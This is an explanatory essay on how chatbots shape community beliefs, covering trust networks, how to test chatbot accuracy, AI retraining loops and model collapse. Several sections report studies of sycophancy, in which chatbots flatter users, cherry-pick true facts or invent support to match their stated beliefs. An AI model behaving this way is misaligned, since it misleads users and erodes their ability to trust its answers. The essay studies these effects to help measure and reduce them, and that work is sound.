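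People can learn how reliable a chatbot is from experience and from each other. Bu, Melatos and Evans (2025), in *How trust networks shape students' opinions*, simulate a class in which some students use an AI tool for their assignments and others never do. After each assignment, the users update their opinion of the tool based on their mark. All the students then shift their opinions a quarter of the way towards the average opinion of classmates they trust, or away from that of classmates they distrust.

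When everyone trusts everyone else, the whole class works out how good the tool is, including those who never use it. A single stubborn student with a wrong opinion prevents this and makes the others' opinions swing back and forth indefinitely. If nobody trusts anybody, all the students settle on an opinion, but only a minority are right. In classes of about a hundred or more with a mix of trust and distrust, students are more likely to adopt the stubborn student's opinion than the correct one.

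The real problem is probably harder, because the simulated students get a mark every time and most chatbot users never find out whether an answer was right. Even someone who checks five answers from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time has about a one in three chance of finding no mistakes. Residents of a town could do better by pooling their checks, as long as they report failures as well as successes.

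### A test of answers and beliefs

The test should begin with questions that people actually ask. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that looking up information, writing, and processing documents make up 89.5% of users' political messages to AI, and much of this is practical help in dealing with institutions. A test of only propaganda or election questions would miss most of that. The assessor can collect questions from users who agree to share them, then add more about breaking news and local topics, and more in smaller languages. The assessor should report results for each group separately, along with an average weighted by how often people ask each kind of question.

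About 100 questions per group is a reasonable minimum. With that many, if the true error rate is 20%, the estimate will usually fall within 8 percentage points of it. The assessor should write down the correct answers and define what counts as an error before seeing any chatbot answers. Two people should then rate each answer without knowing which chatbot produced it. For breaking news, the assessor has to save the chatbot answers immediately and have them rated once the facts are clear.

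Assessors should ask the chatbot each question several times, on different days and in both neutral and leading forms, through the same app the public uses. Repetition shows whether an answer is stable, though a stable answer can still be wrong. It also can't replace a wide range of questions. If errors on the same question have a correlation of 0.8, asking 200 questions five times each gives about as much information as asking 238 questions once. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert interviewed by NPR, recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again because, he says, the second answer is usually better. Assessors can test this by rating both answers.

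To measure the effect on beliefs, the assessor should ask people for an estimate and how sure they are of it, then randomly assign them to use the chatbot, search the web or do neither. Everyone answers again right afterwards and about four weeks later. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a study of political conversations with a chatbot in the United States and India, likewise measured knowledge and confidence separately. If confidence rises and accuracy doesn't, people will pass on their mistakes with more conviction.

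Suppose the test covers nitrate levels in many wells, the chatbot is right 80% of the time, and residents' typical errors are as follows:

| Average distance from the true level (milligrams) | Before | Straight after | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gave a right answer | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Chatbot gave a wrong answer | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| All chatbot users | 14 | 10.2 | 11.4 |
| Web search | 14 | 10 | 11 |
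| Neither | 14 | 14 | 14 |

On average, the chatbot is about as good as a web search. But one user in five ends up further from the truth than before, and most of that harm remains after four weeks. If the chatbot were right only half the time about local wells, its users' average error straight after the conversation would be 13.5 milligrams, barely lower than with no help.

The first two rows need careful interpretation. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that randomly assigning people to a chatbot shows the effect of the assignment, but not of what the chatbot told them. People influence the conversation through their questions and replies, and those who get wrong answers may have asked harder questions. To isolate the effect of a wrong answer, the assessor has to randomize who sees a right answer and who sees a wrong one. Everyone shown a wrong answer should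 get a correction after the final survey, or straight after the conversation if the false answer could affect their health.

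## Testing whether chatbots repeat users' own beliefs back to them

A chatbot that answers neutral questions accurately can still mislead users who mention their beliefs, because it may tend to agree with them. Researchers call this tendency *sycophancy*. Sycophancy matters for social learning because the more readily a chatbot agrees, the weaker its agreement is as evidence that the user is right.

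Suppose a resident who is 60% sure the well is safe tells a chatbot that it is, and the chatbot agrees. If the chatbot agrees with 90% of people who are right and 10% of people who are wrong, its agreement multiplies the resident's odds by nine, so the resident should become 93% sure. If it agrees with 90% of people whether they are right or wrong, its agreement provides no evidence, and the resident should stay at 60%. The resident can't tell from a single conversation which kind of chatbot this is.

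### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, work out what such a chatbot does to Bayesian users who don't suspect it. All users start with the same belief $p(h)$ in each hypothesis $h$. Each tells the chatbot one hypothesis, $h^*$, chosen in proportion to those beliefs. The chatbot replies with a piece of data $d$ of the kind that would turn up if $h^*$ were true, and the user treats it as new evidence about the world. Averaged over all users and replies, the belief in $h$ afterwards is:

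$$\sum_{d}\frac{p(d\mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'}p(d\mid h')\,p(h')}\;\sum_{h^*}p(d\mid h^*)\,p(h^*)=\sum_d p(d\mid h)\,p(h)=p(h)$$

The fraction is Bayes' rule. The sum over $h^*$ is how often the chatbot gives the reply $d$, which equals the denominator, so the two cancel. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, which leaves $p(h)$. The calculation doesn't include the true state, so the average belief can't move towards it.

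For example, suppose 100 residents are each 60% sure the water is safe. Sixty tell the chatbot it is safe and forty say it is unsafe. The chatbot gives each resident a strip reading, which supports the resident's statement 70% of the time, so 54 residents hear "safe" and 46 hear "unsafe". The first group becomes 78% sure the water is safe and the second 39% sure, but the average is still 60%. If everyone keeps asking about the same hypothesis, sixty people end up almost certain that the water is safe and forty almost certain that it isn't. If the water were unsafe and the readings were real, the average would fall to 51% after one reply and keep falling.

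Batista and Griffiths tested the idea by asking 557 people to find the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, people stated a guess and how sure they were of it. Between rounds, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them new triples. Someone who guesses "the numbers go up by 2" learns nothing from 8-10-12, because it fits both rules, but 14-2-8 would show that the guess is wrong, because it fits only the real rule.

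| Triples the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to break the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot's own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth version was told to praise people's thinking but not which triples to give, and 11.8% of the people who used it found the rule. People using the default chatbot did about as badly as those using the one that deliberately confirmed their guesses. Random triples also helped people more than triples chosen to contradict their guesses, so making a chatbot argue with its users is not an obvious fix.

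Among people who got random triples, 16% dropped out without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Even if all of that 16% had failed, about 25% of the people who got random triples would have found the rule. A more serious limitation is that the task was a five-minute puzzle with little at stake. The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it doesn't show how large the effect is when people ask about their health or their water.

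### A hundred rounds of agreement

The marketing news site PPC Land describes a 2026 study in which Kartik Chandra and others at MIT and the University of Washington simulated longer conversations. A user starts out 50% sure of a claim and in each round states an opinion for or against it, with probabilities that match their current belief. The chatbot looks up two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, making it up if necessary.

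The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each reply multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favour of one side or the other. Twelve more replies for one side than for the other make the user 99% sure. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, from 0% to 100% of replies, and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot, almost none did. The share was significantly higher when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it reached one half at 100%, where the replies contain no information about the truth and users become certain of whichever side they happened to favour early on.

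The first remedy tested was to stop the chatbot from inventing facts, though it could still choose which of its two facts to report. When a user states the false claim, the chatbot can report a true fact supporting that claim unless both facts point to the truth, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). So 64% of the replies support the falsehood, although only 40% of the facts do. A fact-checker would approve every reply. The user is misled by treating each fact as typical, when the chatbot chose it to match the user's claim.

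The model's settings imply that about 15% of users would become 99% sure of the falsehood if the chatbot always selected facts this way, compared with less than 1% for an impartial chatbot. Truthfulness therefore removes most, but far from all, of the harm in this model. The simulated rate was significantly higher than the rate for an impartial chatbot even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic.

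The second remedy was to warn users that the chatbot might be sycophantic. These users estimated how often it was as the conversation went on. The share who became 99% sure of the falsehood stayed below about 1.5%, but it was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. The share declined when more than 60% of replies were sycophantic, because constant agreement is easy to notice. But users who notice it stop listening and stay near 50% confidence, so they avoid the false belief without learning the truth.

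Combining the remedies did not remove the effect either. When at least 20% of replies were sycophantic, users were still misled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. The truthful chatbot misled informed users more often than the one that invented facts, probably because users find it harder to notice that facts have been selected than that they have been invented. If a chatbot with a billion users misled 0.1% of them, that would be a million people.

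The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* describes the model as far removed from real use and says it is an open question how often such spirals happen to real people. It is also unclear what level of sycophancy is realistic. Chandra and colleagues cite rates of 50% to 70% from a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues, but Batista and Griffiths note that models in that study changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. The higher figure is probably a poor guide to how often sycophancy misleads people.

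The simulated users also hear only from the chatbot, while most real users hear from other people too. When someone already nearly certain of the falsehood asks the truthful but selective chatbot about it, each reply moves them an average of 0.28 steps towards the falsehood (0.64 − 0.36), where a step is one multiplication of the odds by 1.5. An independent fact from a neighbour moves them an average of 0.2 steps towards the truth (0.6 − 0.4). Two such facts per chatbot reply are enough to bring them back eventually, but one is not. Against a chatbot that invents support every time, they would need more than five per reply. Information that neighbours merely pass on from their own chatbots would not count as independent.

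### Extra weight on one's own belief

In a network of DeGroot learners, a chatbot that returns the user's current belief acts like extra weight on that belief. This is an inference from the DeGroot rule, not an experimental finding. If person $i$ gives the chatbot a weight $w_i$ and shares the rest among the usual sources, the rule becomes:

$$p_i(t) = w_i\,p_i(t-1) + (1-w_i)\sum_j T_{ij}\,p_j(t-1)$$

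Each person's new influence is their old influence divided by $1-w_i$, then rescaled so that everyone's influence adds up to 1. People therefore gain influence if they consult such a chatbot more than their neighbours do, because they hold on to their own beliefs for longer while others keep listening to them.

On the street, Ada, Ben and Cleo had influences of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 and agreed on 51, although their pooled evidence gave 45. If Ada alone gives half her weight to a chatbot that echoes her belief, the influences become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. They then agree on 56.4, and the learning gap nearly doubles from 6 to 11.4. If Cleo does this instead of Ada, all three have equal influence and happen to agree on exactly 45. The chatbot's effect on the learning gap depends on whether the people who use it most have better or worse evidence than the rest.

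If everyone gives the same weight to a chatbot that echoes their current belief, the final belief doesn't change, but people take longer to reach it. The two streets that started 20 milligrams apart and gave each other 40% of their attention came within one milligram in two rounds. With half of everyone's weight on an echo, they would need six. A chatbot that kept repeating each user's first belief would be worse, since the streets would never agree. With the same weights, they would end up 11 milligrams apart.

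### How sycophantic current models are

In the largest recent comparison, all 102 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. For each of 30 decisions, such as how much to invest in a fund or how high a tax bill would be, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, wrote two opening messages from users who leaned in opposite directions. They sent all 60 messages to models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chatbots in September 2026, and counted the arguments in each reply. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024.

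Telling a chatbot to put accuracy above agreement can make it less likely to repeat users' beliefs back to them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that this instruction reduced how often GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views from 71.7% to 54.8% on one set of questions. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing for another answer, the instruction raised the model's accuracy from 59.6% to 81.9%.

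Other tests suggest improvement in the most harmful conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 was much less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o on the benchmark Spiral-Bench. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages in the real conversations it examined told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm and had newer models write the next reply. All the newer models were sycophantic less often than the original chatbots.

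That comparison exaggerates the progress. GPT-4o, which had produced most of the original conversations, also did much better in the replay. Moore and colleagues had selected harmful conversations, so even an unchanged model would probably look better on a second attempt. The replay also left out features such as memory of earlier chats. Newer and larger models were not consistently better than older and smaller ones.

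A single sycophancy score can also be misleading. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) had eleven models judge whether actions were wrong, then pushed back in different ways. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without pushback when the user stated the opposite opinion, but 5 points more often when the user merely questioned the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across models, the size of one effect was almost unrelated to the size of the other.

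Changing an answer isn't always a fault. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pushback by redoing the calculation, and it abandoned wrong answers much more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones when the user asserted a different answer.

### Sycophantic advice can still inform people

Conlon and Schwardmann also had 1,510 people make some of the same 30 decisions, and the results are the best evidence against the gloomier predictions. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided either on their own or after chatting for about three minutes with a chatbot that resembled ordinary products. About 62% of the chatbot's arguments supported the person's leaning, yet talking to it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result,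 82% had expected the gap to widen.

People also made smaller errors on the tasks that had a right answer, though the improvement was modest, at 0.12 standard deviations. This suggests that they learned something, which the narrower gap alone doesn't prove. They became more confident too, which is reasonable if their answers were better.

When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, 77% of its arguments supported the user's leaning, and the gap between people no longer narrowed but stayed about the same as with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, so only unexpected flattery misleads them. In line with this, the gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly.

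This is more consistent with the number puzzle than it first appears. In the puzzle, the chatbot's examples were the only new information, and people had little reason to think it had chosen them to please them. In the decision tasks, the chatbot also supplied facts and calculations that people lacked. An assessor should therefore worry most about questions where a chatbot has little information beyond what the user has told it, such as the condition of a private well.

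Political and personal questions may be different. Naveed and Fain cite a study by Rathje and others in which sycophantic political conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard chatbots had no such effect in that study, and that only some chatbots explicitly instructed to flatter or challenge users did. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found that when novices worked on problem-solving tasks, a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more wrong beliefs than a more sycophantic one.

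Companies may have little reason to reduce sycophancy further. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with different versions of a chatbot. People rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the default. That version was more likely to lower their confidence, but no version had a clear effect on how often they changed their minds. There may also be little demand for more flattery, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot to the more sycophantic one.

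The way people check answers could also lead chatbots to repeat users' beliefs. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that if users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, a company that wants its chatbot to look reliable does best by slanting some answers towards what users believe.

### Asking from both sides

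The basic test is to ask the same question in separate conversations, once with no stated belief and once from each side. For a numerical question, one message might say "I think our well is at about 30 milligrams" and another "about 70". If the chatbot answers 42 to the first and 58 to the second, then it has put a weight of 0.4 on the user's belief:

$$e = \frac{58-42}{70-30} = 0.4$$

A user who gives the chatbot 30% of their weight is then giving an extra 12% to their own belief (0.3 × 0.4).

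The messages should give no reasons for the user's opinion, because a chatbot ought to change its answer when a user offers real evidence. The assessor can test how it responds to evidence separately, by having the user report a laboratory result. A good chatbot changes its answer a lot after the laboratory result and hardly at all after the bare opinion. A chatbot that changes its answer after neither is ignoring evidence, which is a different fault from repeating the user's beliefs.

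Suppose the assessor does the same with 200 yes-or-no questions and gets these results:

| What the user says first | Chatbot's answer is right |
|---|---|
| No opinion | 80% |
| The right answer | 92% |
| The wrong answer | 56% |

If 70% of residents start out with the right answer, the chatbot gives residents the right answer 81% of the time on average, which looks slightly better than in the neutral test. But it gives the right answer only 56% of the time to residents who start out with the wrong one.

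By the same figures, the chatbot agrees with 92% of users who are right and 44% of users who are wrong, so its agreement should multiply a user's odds of being right by about 2.1. Someone who was 60% sure should become 76% sure. If they rely on the 80% from the neutral test, they will multiply their odds by 4 and become 86% sure. Disagreement is stronger evidence than the 80% implies, because the chatbot contradicts users who are wrong seven times as often as users who are right.

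An ordinary accuracy check would miss answers that are true but selective, so the assessor should list the main facts on each side beforehand and record which ones the chatbot mentions to each user. The assessor should also push back after some answers and compare the results with those from otherwise identical conversations that had no pushback, counting changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong. Some conversations should be long, with the chatbot's memory switched on, because Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour when it had more of the earlier conversation to draw on.

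Finally, a randomised trial of the chatbot's effect on beliefs should report separately on residents who started out leaning in opposite directions. If both groups' estimates move towards the measured nitrate level, the chatbot's sycophancy is probably tolerable. If residents who started out wrong become surer without becoming more accurate, the chatbot is failing them, even if its average accuracy is high. A second survey, after everyone has had a few weeks to talk to their neighbours, would show whether other people's evidence corrects those residents' beliefs.

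## Testing whether AI systems learn from beliefs they have shaped

A chatbot that repeats a user's belief affects one conversation. But the belief can spread much further if the user posts it online and a company trains its next model on the post. In this *retraining loop*, an AI system learns from beliefs and text that its earlier outputs shaped. People may then mistake the new model's agreement for fresh evidence.

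Such a loop can also help, because an AI system that learns from everyone can combine evidence that a divided population would combine badly. Whether it helps depends on whose beliefs it learns from, who uses it and how quickly it updates.

### One AI system for the whole network

Acemoglu and colleagues add an AI aggregator to a network of DeGroot learners. In each round it updates its output $a$ from people's beliefs, and people give that output some weight:

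$$a(t+1) = c\,a(t) + (1-c)\sum_j d_j\,p_j(t)$$

$$p_i(t+1) = (1-b_i)\sum_j T_{ij}\,p_j(t) + b_i\,a(t)$$

As for the hubs above, $b_i$ is person $i$'s reliance on the AI system, and $c$ is the system's persistence, the weight it puts on its own previous output. The system updates slowly when $c$ is 0.9 and quickly when $c$ is 0.1. Person $j$'s share of the training data is $d_j$. The system has no evidence of its own, and its first output is the average of people's original signals, weighted by $d_j$.

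Everyone eventually agrees on a belief $p^{**}$. Acemoglu and colleagues' first theorem gives it for any network:

$$p^{**} = \frac{(d+zT)\,p(0)}{1+z\mathbf{1}}, \qquad z = (1-c)\,d\,\big[I-(I-B)T\big]^{-1}$$

Here, $d$ is the row of training shares, $B$ is a matrix whose diagonal entries are each person's reliance, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.

The formula becomes much easier to read if everyone has the same reliance $b$. Let $m_k$ be the average belief, weighted by training shares, that people would hold after $k$ rounds of talk without AI. Expanding the inverse as a series then gives:

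$$p^{**} = H\,m_0 + (1-H)\big[b\,m_1 + b(1-b)\,m_2 + b(1-b)^2 m_3 + \dots\big], \qquad H=\frac{b}{b+1-c}$$

With AI, people's final beliefs are a mixture of the original evidence and the results of fairly short conversations. Without it, their beliefs are the result of endless conversation. AI therefore helps if long conversations distort the evidence and the training shares are reasonable.

### Two streets and one chatbot

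Suppose two streets share a well, and one has twice as many residents as the other. Two people on the same street are five times as likely to be linked as two people on different streets, so the *homophily ratio* is 5. Residents of the larger street therefore give 10/11 of their weight to their own street, and residents of the smaller one give 5/7.

If the larger street's average signal is 1 and the smaller street's is 0, the pooled benchmark is 2/3, because two thirds of the residents live on the larger street. But without AI, everyone settles on 22/29, or about 0.759, because residents of the larger street mostly hear each other.

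Now suppose everyone gives a chatbot 30% of their weight. The table shows the results in milligrams, assuming that the strips average 58 on the larger street and 28 on the smaller one.

| | Final belief (0 to 1) | Nitrate estimate | Learning gap (milligrams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled evidence | 0.667 | 48.0 | 0 |
| Network alone | 0.759 | 50.8 | 2.8 |
| Larger street has 80% of training data, persistence 0.5 | 0.783 | 51.5 | 3.5 |
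| 67%, persistence 0.5 | 0.705 | 49.2 | 1.2 |
| 50%, persistence 0.5 | 0.608 | 46.2 | 1.8 |
| 67%, persistence 0.9 (slow) | 0.682 | 48.5 | 0.5 |
| 67%, persistence 0.1 (fast) | 0.713 | 49.4 | 1.4 |

Without the chatbot, the streets' residents wrongly estimate that the water is above the limit of 50. A chatbot whose training data match the population corrects that mistake, while one that learns mostly from residents of the larger street makes it worse.

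With a persistence of 0.5, giving the larger street any share between about 44% and 76% improves on the network alone. The best share is 60%, less than the street's share of the population, because the chatbot has to offset the extra influence the street already has.

### Why faster updating makes improvement less reliable

These calculations assume that the chatbot's designers know the network and who uses the chatbot. Suppose they choose a share of 67% and a persistence of 0.5, but only the smaller street uses it. The final estimate is then 51.4, worse than with no chatbot, because residents of the smaller street hear even more of the evidence that was already too influential. If only the larger street uses the same chatbot, the final estimate is 48.3, because its residents now hear about the other street's strips.

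In their second theorem, Acemoglu and colleagues address this uncertainty by looking for training shares that would reduce the learning gap at every homophily ratio in a given range and for every combination of reliance in the two groups. They prove that a range of such shares exists when persistence is above a threshold, and that essentially none exist below it.

The theorem assumes strong homophily. The lowest homophily ratio in the range must be more than twice the relative size of the groups, and the highest must be more than twenty times that size. The threshold in the proof is at least 0.5 and can be much higher. For our two streets and ratios from 5 to 50, the proof's formulas give about 0.98.

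A chatbot with a persistence of 0.5 isn't necessarily harmful. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, in a network whose structure is known, for any speed, some range of training shares helps. The test for unknown networks is also severe, since it includes towns where one group relies almost entirely on the AI system and the other almost ignores it.

Slow updating works well in this model because the first output reflects people's evidence before they influenced each other. As persistence approaches 1, the final belief approaches that first output. If the AI system instead starts learning after people have talked for years, slow updating preserves any distortions they have already created.

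Persistence also has to be judged relative to the pace of conversation. If a round lasts a day, a persistence of 0.98 means half the old output fades in about five weeks. A model that a company retrains once a year would probably be slow enough, but a chatbot that searches the web can pick up a new claim the day it appears.

### Giving one group more weight

Designers might try to solve the problem by giving a small group more weight in the training data. The next table shows the learning gap in milligrams for two ways of doing this, with everyone's reliance at 10% and persistence at 0.5.

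| Homophily ratio | Network alone | Larger street has 85% of training data | Larger street has 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The 85% share makes learning worse in every row. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, when both groups rely equally on the AI system, this always happens if the majority's share exceeds $g^2/(g^2+1)$, where $g$ is the ratio of the groups' sizes. For our streets the limit is 80%. Above that limit, the learning gap with the chatbot also keeps growing as homophily rises.

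The effect of favouring the minority is less predictable. When residents of the two streets mix freely, there is little distortion to correct, so the extra weight overcorrects. At a ratio of 5, the extra weight removes most of the gap. When residents hardly talk to people on the other street, the chatbot becomes the main link between the streets, and its bias towards the smaller one dominates. The general result holds when the training share is below one half and reliance is low enough.

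To choose fair training weights, a company therefore needs to know how much the groups already hear from each other, as well as their populations.

### Local and global systems

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI system with several local ones. Suppose residents of the larger street have evidence about the well, and residents of the smaller street have evidence about the local school. Each local system learns about one topic from the street that has evidence on it. That street also relies on the system more than the other street does.

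The table shows how much of the original evidence reaches the final belief. Persistence is 0.5 throughout. Everyone gives 30% of their weight to the global system, which takes 67% of its data from the larger street. People on each street give 30% to the system for their own street's topic and 10% to the system for the other street's topic.

| | The well (larger street's topic) | The school (smaller street's topic) |
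|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 24% |
| One global system | 71% | 29% |
| Two local systems | 88% | 56% |

The global system uses the same training shares for both topics, so its two percentages always add up to 100%. Giving more weight to the people who know about the well means giving less to those who know about the school. The local systems' percentages always add up to more than 100%, so a global system must do worse than the local systems on at least one topic, though it can still do better on the other. If it learned only from the larger street, for example, 90% of the evidence about the well would get through, but only 10% of the evidence about the school.

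This result depends heavily on how the model treats ignorance. People with no evidence about a topic start with a belief of zero, and their neighbours average in that zero as though it were an opinion. If people ignored neighbours who had no opinion, much of the local systems' advantage would disappear.

The theorem also has limited bearing on company size, because it requires that training weights follow knowledge of the topic. A single company could do this by giving more weight to hydrologists on questions about wells and to teachers on questions about schools. In the model, that would count as a set of local systems.

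### When errors die out and when they grow

Bos and Bosi ask whether errors passing between people and an AI system shrink or grow. Let $x_t$ be people's average error and $y_t$ the AI system's error. With $b$ and $c$ as before, and ignoring differences between people that fade over time, their model is:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-v)\big[A(1-b)\,x_t + b(1-f)\,y_t\big]$$

$$y_{t+1} = c\,y_t + (1-c)\,x_t$$

The amplification $A$ measures how much an error grows as people reshare it and rankers promote it. A share $v$ of errors disappears in each round because people check or forget them. A filter removes a share $f$ of the AI system's error before its output reaches anyone.

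Suppose both errors currently equal 1. People's error in the next round will be:

$$R = (1-v)\big[A(1-b)+b(1-f)\big]$$

Both errors shrink toward zero if $R$ is below 1. People's next error is at most $R$ times the larger of the two current errors. The AI system's error is an average of the two, so within two rounds it is also smaller than that larger error by a fixed proportion. The same argument applied to the smaller current error shows that both errors grow if $R$ is above 1.

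This agrees with the boundary that Bos and Bosi derive from the eigenvalues of the system. Their condition also implies that if errors would die out without AI, no filter is needed at any level of reliance on AI. Errors die out without AI when $A(1-v)$ is below 1. With no filter, $R$ is a weighted average of $A(1-v)$ and $1-v$, which are then both below 1, so $R$ is below 1 too. This contradicts Bos and Bosi's conclusion that greater reliance on AI calls for stronger filtering in this case.

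A filter matters only when people's own sharing would make errors grow, and in that case, the more people rely on AI, the less filtering is required. If $A$ is 1.5 and $v$ is 0.2, errors grow by 20% a round without AI.

| Reliance on AI | Share of AI error the filter must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | Even a perfect filter is not enough |
| 20% | More than 75% |
| 30% | More than 33% |
| 40% | More than 12.5% |
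| Above 50% | None |

This happens because the model's AI system passes on errors without amplifying them, while people's resharing multiplies them. Replacing some of that resharing with AI therefore makes the network more stable. This result would be a poor argument for relying on AI if AI answers made people more likely to reshare, because $A$ would then rise with $b$. If people checked more carefully and removed over a third of errors each round, the network would be stable without a filter.

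Bos and Bosi describe the filter as a mathematical projection that replaces the AI system's output with the closest alternative consistent with the truth. It represents practical measures such as fact-checking, testing and data auditing. A filter has to identify errors, which is hardest for new or local questions. Removing the same share of error from the training data instead would give the same stability condition.

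The speed of retraining, $c$, doesn't appear in $R$, so it doesn't affect whether errors die out, but it does affect how long they last. If $A$ is 1.1, $v$ is 0.2 and reliance is 30% with no filter, errors eventually halve about every 7 rounds at a persistence of 0.5, but only every 21 rounds at 0.9. Slow updating preserves old mistakes as well as old evidence, a disadvantage missing from Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

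Homophily also has no effect on $R$, though it makes local errors last longer. A stable network can still be inaccurate. If the AI system in this example never learns and keeps a constant error of 10 units, people's error settles at 6.25 units.

### What happened to model collapse

The best-known warning about retraining loops is model collapse, which can occur when AI systems learn from AI-written text without people in between. Shumailov and colleagues reported it in *Nature* in 2024, after training models repeatedly on earlier models' output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers can avoid it by adding AI-written data to the original data instead of replacing the original.

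Later theory has largely supported both results, because they describe different cases. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) concludes that collapse tends to occur when training lacks enough natural data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse happens when AI-written data replace real data completely, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. However, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of AI-written data can cause collapse.

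A calculation helps reconcile these statements. Suppose a model estimates a well's nitrate level from 100 strips, each with a typical error of 20 milligrams, so its estimate has a typical error of 2 milligrams. The next model learns from 100 artificial readings that the first generates around its estimate. Each new model adds its own sampling error to the errors from earlier models.

| Data for each new model | Typical error after 25 generations (milligrams) | Eventual error |
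|---|---|---|
| Only the last model's readings | 10 | Grows without limit |
| 1% new strips, 99% the last model's readings | 8.9 | 14.2 |
| 10% new strips, 90% the last model's readings | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Original strips plus every later batch of readings | 2.5 | 2.6 |

One per cent of real data stops the error from growing, but only after it has reached about seven times its original size. In the last row, the error hardly rises even though the share of real strips shrinks towards zero. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites a new paper titled *Model collapse is avoidable even as real data vanishes*, and this row is a simple example of how collapse can be avoided in that case.

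Companies can keep their old data, so the total collapse described in 2024 looks avoidable. It is less clear what happens when new human and AI-written text arrive together, as on the web. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) notes that this case has received comparatively little theoretical attention. Old data also can't help with facts that have changed. A 2020 archive may keep a model's grammar intact, but it doesn't include this year's nitrate level.

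### What the models leave out

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people receive evidence only once. In practice, new evidence keeps arriving, which can correct old errors, but an AI system that updates slowly will lag behind it. If a well's nitrate level jumps and people learn of it immediately, a system with a persistence of 0.9, which keeps 90% of its previous estimate at each update, will have incorporated only 65% of the change after ten updates. With a persistence of 0.5, it will have incorporated 99.9%.

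Developers can also train an AI system on evidence that doesn't come from users' beliefs. Suppose a laboratory's correct reading makes up 20% of what the system learns from in each round, in a town where everyone listens equally to everyone else. With a reliance of 30% and a persistence of 0.5, the town's error shrinks toward zero, eventually halving every 17 rounds. If the reading makes up only 5%, halving takes 73 rounds. The town's beliefs would approach a wrong reading in the same way if it never changed, so the reading has to be accurate.

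Acemoglu and colleagues also leave rival AI systems to future research, though their equations cover one simple case. If everyone relies equally on two systems that update at the same speed, the outcome is the same as with one system whose training shares are the average of the two. In that case, competition helps only if the systems' biases offset each other. On our two streets, chatbots that take 80% and 40% of their data from the larger street average 60%, which is almost ideal. But if the residents of each street choose the chatbot that learns mostly from their own neighbours, the streets will hear less from each other.

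### How much of the loop exists

The web now contains a large amount of AI-written text, which is the first part of the loop. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They estimate that in August 2026, about 24% of pages with enough text to analyse contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

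Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used one of the same detectors on 490,000 English-language pages. Its overall figure for July 2026 was much lower, at around 10%, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). The gap is wider when only English pages are compared, since Visokay and colleagues put that share at 33%. They corrected for the detectors' mistakes and included edited text, while Pew reported the share of pages that its detector flagged. Because detectors are imperfect, the trend over time is more certain than the exact share of AI-written pages.

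Pew Research Center also found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. That figure covers only pages whose publication date Pew could find, which made up 10% to 15% of each sample.

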